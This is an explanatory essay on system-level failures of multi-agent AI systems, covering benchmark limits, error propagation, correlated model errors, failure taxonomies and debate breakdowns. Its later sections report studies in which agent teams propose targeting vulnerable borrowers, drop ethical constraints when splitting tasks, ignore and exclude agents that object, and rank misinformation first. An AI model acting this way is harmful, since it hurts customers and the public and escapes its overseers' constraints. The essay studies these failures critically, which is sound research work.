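# Why multi-agent AI systems fail in ways that model benchmarks do not show

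## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment adds

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Companies that build these systems often use benchmarks to help choose the models inside them. A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models under conditions meant to be the same for all. Developers publish the scores when they announce new models, and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, note that the scores also inform procurement guidelines and policy debates. In deployment, however, a model runs alongside other software, agents and servers, and it may face deadlines and sometimes attackers. This can lead to a system-level failure, which is a harmful or wrong outcome that depends on how the components are combined and that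 testing any one component alone could not reveal.

### A refund service with three agents

This section uses an invented example to introduce its terms. A company sells goods online and leaves refunds to three AI agents. An intake agent reads the customer's message and writes up the case, a policy agent looks up the order and decides whether the company's rules allow a refund, and a payments agent sends the money.

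The model is the trained network that produces the text, and all three agents may well run on the same one. An agent is a model that plans and acts over several steps using tools, which are functions it can call (here, an order lookup and a payment). Each model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and controls when it stops. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. All three agents act for the company, but if a customer sends a shopping assistant to argue the claim, the system gains a fourth agent with a different principal.

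The trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, can differ from what happened. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), gives the example of an agent that tells a user their flight is booked. An evaluator has to check whether the airline's database holds a reservation, just as they would have to check whether a reported refund was paid. The stakes also depend on the setting, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. A general chatbot may make up a historical date, a customer service chatbot may make up a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may pay the wrong refund.

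### What goes into a score

To score an agent, testers need a task, one or more attempts at it, and a grader, which is the logic that marks each attempt. Anthropic gives an example of grading for a refund agent. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, the agent must have verified the customer's identity and stayed under a spending limit, and a second model judges whether it showed empathy. Testers then average the marks over all attempts and tasks to get the score.

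An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, if the attempts are independent). The 75% figure may be the useful one for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but anyone running a refund desk has to care about the 42%.

The larger omission is easier to see with the outcome written as a function. For a task *x*,

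outcome = *f*(model, harness, infrastructure, other agents, adversary, time; *x*)

| Factor | In the refund service | In a typical model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One or several, which vendors update | The thing under comparison |
| Harness | The company's own instructions, tools and stopping rules | One harness for all models, or each developer's choice |
| Infrastructure | Busy servers, a payment system that is sometimes slow | A test machine with set limits |
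| Other agents | Two more company agents, perhaps a customer's assistant | None, or one simulated partner |
| Adversary | Customers who lie, instructions hidden in an attachment | Usually none |
| Time | Months of operation under changing rules | Short runs from a clean start |

The benchmark averages over *x* and nothing else. It changes the model from one line of the leaderboard to the next and fixes the other five factors at whatever values the testers happened to choose. (Even the averaging uses the benchmark's mix of tasks, which need not resemble the company's.)

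Moving to deployment can change which model is better if the factors interact. If each factor instead added or subtracted the same amount for every model, the better model on the benchmark would still be better for refunds. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 76% in the benchmark's harness, but A scores 71% and B 78% in the company's harness. These numbers are made up, but the pattern has some support. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test for comparing harnesses, cites a finding that proprietary models perform best within their makers' own agent software. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, concludes that anyone who compares two published scores is comparing two systems. It also cites evidence that the computing resources allotted to a test can change the pass rate even when the model and harness stay the same.

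Average failure rates are also misleading when a system faces an attacker. A system may fail on 1% of randomly chosen requests, but an attacker who finds the requests that cause failures can send only those.

### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers had this argument long before language models existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of the reactor core melted. Four things failed, of which three had failed before and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct and yet misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the injection of cooling water, which made the accident worse. Perrow wrote in *Normal Accident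 at Three Mile Island* (1981) that such accidents "emerge from the characteristics of the systems themselves."

Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, describes two characteristics that matter most. The first is complex interaction, in which parts share components and feed back into one another, and operators learn the state of the system only indirectly, so small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw. The second is tight coupling, in which steps follow a fixed order with no slack or substitutes, and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which is the combination Perrow worried about.

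The refund service has some of both. If its three agents run on one model, they share that model's blind spots. The policy agent knows the customer only through the intake agent's notes. Paying refunds within seconds makes the coupling tight, and a day's delay would loosen it. No benchmark score for the model measures any of this. But Perrow considered system accidents rare and component failures far more common, and he attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster to large, avoidable mistakes. His theory therefore doesn't justify assuming that most AI failures come from interactions.

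Perrow's accidents begin with something breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that an accident can happen without anything breaking. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers of its control computer had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as instructed. But catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

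Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so better components would not have helped. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* also describes the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software followed its requirements and treated it as touchdown, shutting down the engines too early.

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of the whole system. For example, one can state how reliable a valve is, but whether it is safe depends on the plant. A benchmark score estimates something close to reliability for one component under the testers' conditions.

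In a refund system with three agents, the intake agent may record that a parcel never arrived when it only knows that the customer said so. The policy agent then approves the refund because its rule is to approve refunds for undelivered parcels, and the payments agent pays it because it was approved. Each agent has followed its instructions and could get full marks on a test of its own job, but no one has checked with the courier whether the parcel was delivered.

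The analogy is weak in one respect, because language models have no specification as complete as the one for the reactor software. That written specification made it possible to establish that the software had not failed. Leveson notes in her book that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. Engineers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the policy agent's credulity in the refund example was a mistake by the model or the result of a missing instruction in the harness.

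Perrow and Leveson also disagree about remedies. Perrow argues that the most dangerous of these systems should be abandoned, scaled back or completely redesigned, because added safeguards bring added complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that this is true of only one kind of safeguard, redundancy, and that engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a ship needs lifeboats whatever sinks it. For something like a refund service, their argument looks stronger, since a cap on daily payouts is easy to add and limits the loss from errors that nobody predicted.

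### Safety as a property of the deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were early to apply this way of thinking to AI. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the malicious content is in the attachment, which the model writing the email is never given. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

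Their case is strongest where the model lacks the relevant information, and they limit it themselves. The essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies to accidents and hidden instructions "though less strongly", and they do not call model testing useless. Some outputs, such as AI-made sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects to blanket statements in either direction because some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system. He is right about where to put defences, but his reply does not refute the essay's main point, that a model's test results cannot settle whether a deployment is safe.

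### What reviewers found, and what newer tests add

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre surveyed complaints about benchmarks in about 110 studies published between 2014 and 2024. One recurring complaint is that people treat the result of a single evaluation as a measure of a model's general abilities. Another is that the vast majority of benchmarks use only text. They also report that AI audits often neglect the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. They cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, of which no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

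For their review, Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper, followed its references and citations, and kept articles mainly about the flaws of benchmarks. This selection skews the review toward criticism, so it is useful for learning what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it does. The review also stops at the end of 2024, and testing has changed since then.

Many current benchmarks give the model tools and an environment. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent repairs real bugs reported in software projects and is graded by the projects' own tests, while in OSWorld it operates a whole computer. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench use a second model to play a customer of a shop or an airline. Anthropic saw its model Claude Opus 4.5 "fail" a flight-booking task there by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the passenger better. Whether that was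 a failure depends on whether the agent was working for the airline or the passenger, and a single score for the task cannot record both judgments.

Other recent tests also vary the harness. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) pairs nine models with five harnesses and reports on 45 systems. *When Agents Fail* (2026) crosses up to four models with four harnesses, runs every task four times, and changes one component at a time, which is how one would estimate the function above for two of its six factors. Some benchmarks therefore do include tools or other parties, but they tend to add one factor and hold the rest fixed. The simulated customer in τ-bench is a second party, but the testers supply it, and it does not use a shopping assistant or a stolen account.

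Holding conditions fixed also makes benchmarks useful. If the harness, the machine and the customer all changed between two runs, no one could tell whether a better result came from a better model. A fixed set of tasks lets a team rerun the same test after every change, and Anthropic reports that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days, while others face weeks of checking.

Benchmarks are also cheap to run, or at least they used to be. According to Weidinger and colleagues, older language tests ran on a laptop within a few hours, whereas running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. By July 2026 some testers of models' security skills were telling the news site Axios that the cost of larger tests was becoming prohibitive (*The people testing AI for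 danger can't keep up*). Even so, a company with thirty candidate models can use published scores to discard most of them and test two or three in its refund service, rather than build the service thirty times. Singapore AISI considers leaderboard scores insufficient for judging deployed systems but accepts them as a starting point, and it concedes that results from system tests are hard to compare across deployments. A thorough trial of one company's refund service may be of little use to another company deciding which model to buy.

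## How errors pass between cooperating agents

When agents cooperate, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The result therefore depends both on how often agents make mistakes and on what later agents do with those mistakes.

### Ten steps and a checker

Suppose a refund takes ten steps, from reading the customer's message to sending the money, and the agents get each step right 95% of the time. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, the refund comes out right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

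Now add a checker after each step. Let *p* be the error rate per step, *n* the number of steps, and *c* the share of errors that the checker catches and repairs. Then

success rate = (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

A checker that catches 80% of errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1% and raises the success rate to 90%. One that catches only 40% leaves an error rate of 3% and a success rate of 74%. A company could also reach 74% without a checker by buying a model that gets 97% of steps right instead of 95%. In this example, the weaker checker makes up for a difference between models that would look clear on a leaderboard.

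The formula assumes that the checker has the information it needs, never spoils a correct step, and checks every step. If the company instead checks only finished refunds, catches 80% of the bad ones and reruns those once from the start, the success rate is about 79% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.60).

Independence is a strong assumption too, and results can be better or worse than it predicts. Suppose the agents never err in half the cases, which are easy, and get each step right 90% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95% per step, but 67% of refunds now come out right, because the errors are concentrated in the same cases. But a mistake at one step can also cause mistakes at later steps. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers planted an error in the instructions of a system's first agent and measured the share of agents that had adopted it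 after each message. In workflows arranged as a chain, that share rose step by step as the error passed from one agent to the next.

The paper's model of this spread also covers agents with several neighbours. Each exposure gives an agent another chance to adopt the error, so if the chance is 30% after one exposure, it is 51% after two independent exposures (1 − 0.7²). Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment is evidence about how errors spread, not how often they arise.

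### Three voters with one blind spot

Designers can also give the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. Take three agents that each err 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to err independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because of a shared flaw. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared flaw, that flaw makes all three wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, they err independently at a rate of 5.26%. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of all cases, about twice the rate for agents whose errors are all independent.

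Adding voters does little to correct errors that agents share. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5.1% of the time when half of each agent's errors are shared by all of them. In the second case, no number of voters can bring the error rate below 5%. A benchmark that scores models one at a time would give every agent 90% in both cases.

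A checker that catches 80% of errors in general may likewise catch far fewer of the errors that its own model tends to make. If its catch rate drops to 40%, the success rate of the ten-step refund falls from 90% to 74%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much different models' mistakes overlap. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

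On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong would choose the same wrong option 33% of the time if they picked at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers found no public statement of any link between them.

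Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who had never met would probably also agree on a wrong answer more than a third of the time. However, the reason for the agreement doesn't affect the outcome of a vote. If two of three agents choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the agent that is right. If they choose different wrong answers, the vote is a three-way tie, which at least lets the system detect a problem.

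The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the "half" in the voting example refers to how often they are wrong on the same cases. The 60% therefore can't go straight into the formula, but it does suggest that independence is a poor default assumption.

Mixing models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In the study's regression, coming from the same company added 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions, both small next to the average agreement. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after controlling for company and, where data existed, architecture and size. The models date from early 2025 or before and the questions are multiple-choice, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that act through tools. In a smaller test closer to office work, 20 models rated how well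 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Each judge therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones. A company that uses one model to grade another should check some of the grades against answers known to be correct.

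### What goes wrong in the traces

The arithmetic treats all errors alike, so finding out what the errors are requires reading traces. Mert Cemri and colleagues did this on a large scale for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and produced a list of 14 failure modes called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts identified the modes by analysing traces, and a language model then labelled traces in bulk. Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement between labellers on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

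The table groups the failure modes into MAST's three categories, using the definitions from later papers that apply MAST, such as *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025). The examples from the refund service are invented.

| Category | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The policy agent looks up the same order again and again |
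| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The customer has two open orders, and the policy agent picks one without asking the intake agent which is meant |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking wrongly | The payments agent reports a refund as paid when the bank has only received the request |

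*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.8% of failures to the first category, 36.9% to the second and 21.3% to the third. These figures come from an earlier version of MAST with just over 200 traces, when the first category was still called "specification issues", so they may not hold for the 1,642 traces. The percentages are shares of the failures the labellers found, and a single run can contain several failures.

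People have drawn conclusions that these numbers don't support. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) cite MAST for the claim that 79% of failures originate in specification and coordination rather than in the limits of the underlying model. That figure is the sum of MAST's first two categories, which describe what went wrong in a trace but don't identify the cause. For example, an agent that disobeys a clear instruction falls in the first category, but it may well have disobeyed because its model is weak. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also write that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at rates of 41% to 87%, although by their own account the traces came from coding, maths and general-purpose tasks.

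The traces come from old models, and whether better models would fix these failures is a separate question. MAST is also based on systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among the others and combines their results), so some of its failure modes do not apply to agents with separate principals, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. The list is most useful as a guide to where checks could go. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches its three categories to the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs between agents (which single-agent benchmarks do not have), and the test for whether the joint work is finished.

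### The same models in five arrangements

MAST is a catalogue of failed runs, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Google, tested this by running the same tasks with single agents and with teams, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, where a configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. An earlier version, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarised for Google in January under the same title, had 180 configurations on four benchmarks.

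The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step merges their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator, while the agents in a decentralised team debate directly. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. The table shows the results for financial analysis and for PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft. The last column gives the study's "error amplification" factor, which is explained below.

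| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% success | 56.8% success | 1.0 |
| Independent | +57% | −70% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | +81% | −50% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | +75% | −42% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | 5.1 |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. The 81% gain was a rise from 35% to 63%, and the 70% loss was a fall from 57% to 17%.

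The two tasks differ in how well they divide. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, but in PlanCraft each action changes the inventory that the next action uses. A single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though the recipe takes one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job, crafting the wall, was necessary. Effects were smaller on the other benchmarks. On office tasks, the teams ranged from 11% worse than the single agent to 6% better.

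The models' individual scores would not have predicted these results. The same models did better in teams than alone on the finance task but worse on the planning task, so a company that chose its arrangement from the finance results would have done badly at planning.

### How much the comparison can bear

The study aimed to give every arrangement the same computing budget, but the budgets seem only loosely matched. Its appendix lists a maximum of 10 iterations for a single agent and 27 for a decentralised team (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each). Some of the finance gain may therefore come from extra reading rather than coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov discuss a more general version of this objection from Ao and colleagues, who showed that if two arrangements also differ in what information reaches the agents, nobody can attribute a difference in results to coordination.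 The planning losses are harder to explain this way, because the teams lost despite any extra budget.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions, using one model, fixed tools and no web search. No two differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

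Kim, Gu and colleagues also derive a practical rule from their data: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. Some results from the two added benchmarks fit this rule. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of software bugs alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 75% alone and 55% to 70% in teams, depending on the type of team. But each of these benchmarks had only 20 tasks, so the typical margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

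The paper's data don't establish this rule, though it may still be right. The paper's conclusion calls this ceiling the most robust effect and cites p-values of 0.004 and 0.018 under two stricter tests. In its tables, those values are for the single-agent score alone, so they show only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. The term that represents the ceiling combines that score with the number of agents, and its p-values are 0.105 and 0.084.

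The formula that predicts performance from the model, the task and the arrangement also changed between versions. It explained 51% of the variation in held-out data in the earlier version and explains 37% in the newest. The researchers say it still picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. However, when they tested three newer models on web browsing, it picked the hybrid team for all three, although a centralised or decentralised team performed best each time.

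The study also tested teams that mixed models, which is relevant to the shared blind spots described above. On the web-browsing test, seven centralised teams that combined two models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger one, while six mixed decentralised teams gained 2 points on average. Most of these mixtures brought in a weaker model, and in the centralised teams any benefit from variety did not make up for the loss of ability.

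### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

The study's most striking number is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. It is easy to read this as saying that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, and the earlier version of the paper did define the factor as a ratio of failure rates:

amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

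With this definition, a ratio of 17.2 is impossible. In the earlier version, single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed at every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. Independent teams failed at 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. Suppose *n* agents work on separate subtasks, each errs with probability *p*, and the whole job fails if any error survives. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *np*. The ratio therefore cannot exceed the number of agents, and the independent teams in the Google-led study had three. (*Biological Motifs* nevertheless quotes the 17.2 next to its theorem.)

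The newest version of the study separates two factors, keeping the ratio of failure rates as the "task-level" factor. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are now "trace-level" factors, which the researchers estimated from the text of the traces, with the single agent set to 1. They describe the trace-level factor as a measure of how failures compound through the agents' interactions, but they give no formula for it. Because it measures what happens inside a run, a company can't use it to work out how many more customers would get a wrong refund.

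The paper's earlier version reports that teams whose agents check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams thus "amplify" errors 4.4 times but still end up with fewer of them than a single agent. In the newest version, the trace-level factor has no significant direct effect on performance (p = 0.66). The ranking is still plausible because an orchestrator that reviews outputs before merging them can catch some errors, and an independent team has no such reviewer.

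Coordination also introduces new errors. The earlier version counted cases in which agents misread a message, clashed over who does what, or lost track of the shared state. The rate was 1.8% for centralised teams, 3.2% for decentralised ones and 12.4% for hybrid ones, which have the most channels. Centralised teams were better than single agents at keeping earlier facts in view. However, this depends on what the orchestrator passes on, and it can leave out an ethical constraint as easily as a delivery date.

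### How a discussion loses the right answer

Debate between agents is supposed to correct errors that voting cannot, because an agent that is right can explain why. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how often debate does this. They ran 7,300 discussions on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields, usually with three, five or seven agents. In most of these tasks, the agents answered alone in the first round. In later rounds they saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers. A discussion ended when all the agents agreed or after five rounds at most, and a moderator chose the answer if they still disagreed.

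Of these discussions, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond the first round. A language model labelled the errors in these 3,211. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 200, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for broad categories of error. The agents ran on open models, some small, so the rates below are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Errors were most common in the second round, just after the agents first saw one another's answers. First-round errors were mostly individual ones, such as misreading the question. In the second round, the agents began to agree too early, and errors in later rounds were mainly failures to correct mistakes. Premature agreement also tended to precede other problems. After it occurred, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable discussions without it.

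Across all the study's discussions in six of the fields, including those that ended well, the first-round majority was wrong 61% of the time. The group then reached the right answer in about a third of those cases. When the first-round majority was right, the group abandoned the right answer in about 9% of cases. The rate of recovery from a wrong majority ranged from about 61% for medical questions to 11% for ethical ones.

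In the most worrying cases, a minority of agents had the right answer from the beginning. Such a minority won the group over in 5.8% of discussions and lost in 13.5%. When there was a correct minority, it prevailed about 41% of the time in groups of three agents, but only about 12% of the time in groups of seven. When it lost, a benchmark would have scored its agents as correct even though the system gave a wrong answer.

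The researchers conclude that groups of agents fail mainly because they do not recover from mistakes, and less because they make them. They found recovery failures in 95% of the failed discussions, but a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover, so their comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Of the successful discussions, 91% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning occurred in 35% of both the successful and the failed ones. But agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failed discussions and only 8% of the successful ones.

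Part of that gap may come from the labelling. The model that labelled the failed discussions was given their outcome, but the researchers withheld the outcome of the successful ones. They therefore advise interpreting only the large differences. They also found that teams running on a single model have more recovery failures than mixed teams, but this finding should be disregarded because, as an appendix explains, the two kinds of team answered different questions.

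The agents' own confidence was a poor warning sign. It rose by about 10 points during discussions that ended wrong, to an average of 89 out of 100, and by about 6 points during those that ended right, to an average of 93. The researchers had more success with a simple statistical model that uses none of the agents' written discussion, only who changed their answer, how the group is split and how confident the agents say they are. It predicted 69% of cases of premature agreement at least a round in advance, but 40% of its warnings were false.

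Access to evidence made the largest difference of any factor tested. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three agents to seven had no significant effect. If the agents in a refund service disagree about whether a parcel arrived, giving them access to the courier's records would probably help more than adding four more agents.

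## Group behaviour that no single agent shows

A group of agents can do something that each member would refuse to do alone, even when no agent gets a fact wrong. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, such as being open to correction, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has.

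### How a constraint gets lost

Suppose a manager at the refund company asks an orchestrator to cut refund costs by a fifth while still paying every customer who is owed a refund. The orchestrator splits the job between two workers. One finds out which customers tend to abandon a claim when the company asks for more documents. The other writes software that requests more documents from any list of customers.

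The list is ordinary customer research, and the software is a standard fraud control. When the orchestrator connects them, the company demands paperwork from exactly the customers who will give up, and its costs fall because they don't get the money they are owed. The orchestrator's instructions included the constraint, but it left the constraint out of both tasks because it didn't seem relevant to either.

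Some constraints still hold after this kind of splitting. If the manager had set a budget of $900, the orchestrator could have given each worker $450, and the total would stay within budget as long as neither worker overspent. The rule about refunds can't be divided this way. Copying it into both workers' instructions helps only if one of them can see enough of the other's work to notice the problem.

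### Twelve tasks for an AI organisation

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of real models behave like this. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to "AI organizations", teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, but they also tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini.

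In ten of the tasks, the organisation is a consultancy that writes a proposal for a client. Managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the final text. The single agent gets the same list of roles and simulates the discussion by itself. Each scenario is based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or individual. In one, a bank wants higher profits from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. The lender Countrywide paid $335 million to settle claims of discrimination in a similar case.

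Seven models from different developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7. They graded business value with a rubric based on consulting competitions, and ethics with eight questions adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Shen and colleagues' own summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reports the bank results on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent averaged 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation averaged 0.8 and 0.35. In a typical run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes. An organisation proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, selling them loans that lead to refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

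The other two tasks are software projects, in which a project manager divides the work among coders who approve one another's code. One team builds a system that recommends 50 news articles, and the researchers measure the number of views and the share of misinformation. The other builds a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the researchers measure the cost and the share of cases missed. They do not need a model to judge these results.

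With Opus 4.1, organisations of agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all 12 tasks, on average. In one news run, for example, the team's documentation set the goal of minimising misinformation, but its code ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of its recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team's documentation had also raised the limit on misinformation to under 20%, from under 5% in the task description.

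This looks more like a bug than a decision to accept misinformation. Putting suspicious articles first makes sense in a queue for human moderators, so one agent may have written the ranking for that purpose and another may have misunderstood it. This ranking also raised the business score, because the researchers had given false articles more views on average.

In the consultancies, agents with broad roles emailed their colleagues about ethical problems. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored these emails and then left the senders out of later ones. An agent that objects can stop a job only if the others need it to finish the job, and here they could continue without it. Some objectors also settled for adding compliance language to a proposal they could have opposed. The researchers found these patterns by reading transcripts, so the findings show that agents sometimes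 bypass objectors, but not how often.

Across 90 randomly drawn consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the organisation's structure (its hierarchy and who could email whom) had only small effects. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a much larger effect.

### How much of the gap is real

On the consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the organisation's on the seven-point scale. Refusals, which scored 6.86 on average, explain about 22% of this gap, because it fell to 2.27 points when the researchers removed them all. The single agent's remaining proposals averaged 5.75.

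These averages suggest that the single agent refused, or proposed something else, in more than half of its runs. If it did so mostly in the harshest scenarios, its remaining proposals would come from milder ones, and 2.27 would overstate the gap.

The work on correlated errors in the last section suggests that models grading ethics may share blind spots, so people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They judged what each proposal would do if carried out, and gave no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but in the same direction, and it remained when refusals were excluded (0.70 against 0.38). However, only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the level of agreement between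 raters is unknown.

The finding that organisations are "more effective" is weaker. The business rubric marks a proposal down for pivoting to a more ethical problem than the one the client posed, and it rewards the most aggressive timeline possible, so a refusal scores badly for business almost by definition. The scenarios were also designed to make business and ethics conflict. This makes them useful for detecting a difference, but they give little indication of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work, and a team that writes a tax guide or fixes a login page may never face one.

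### Newer models and attempted repairs

A natural hope is that better-trained models will make better-behaved organisations. Shen and colleagues compared the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.5, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

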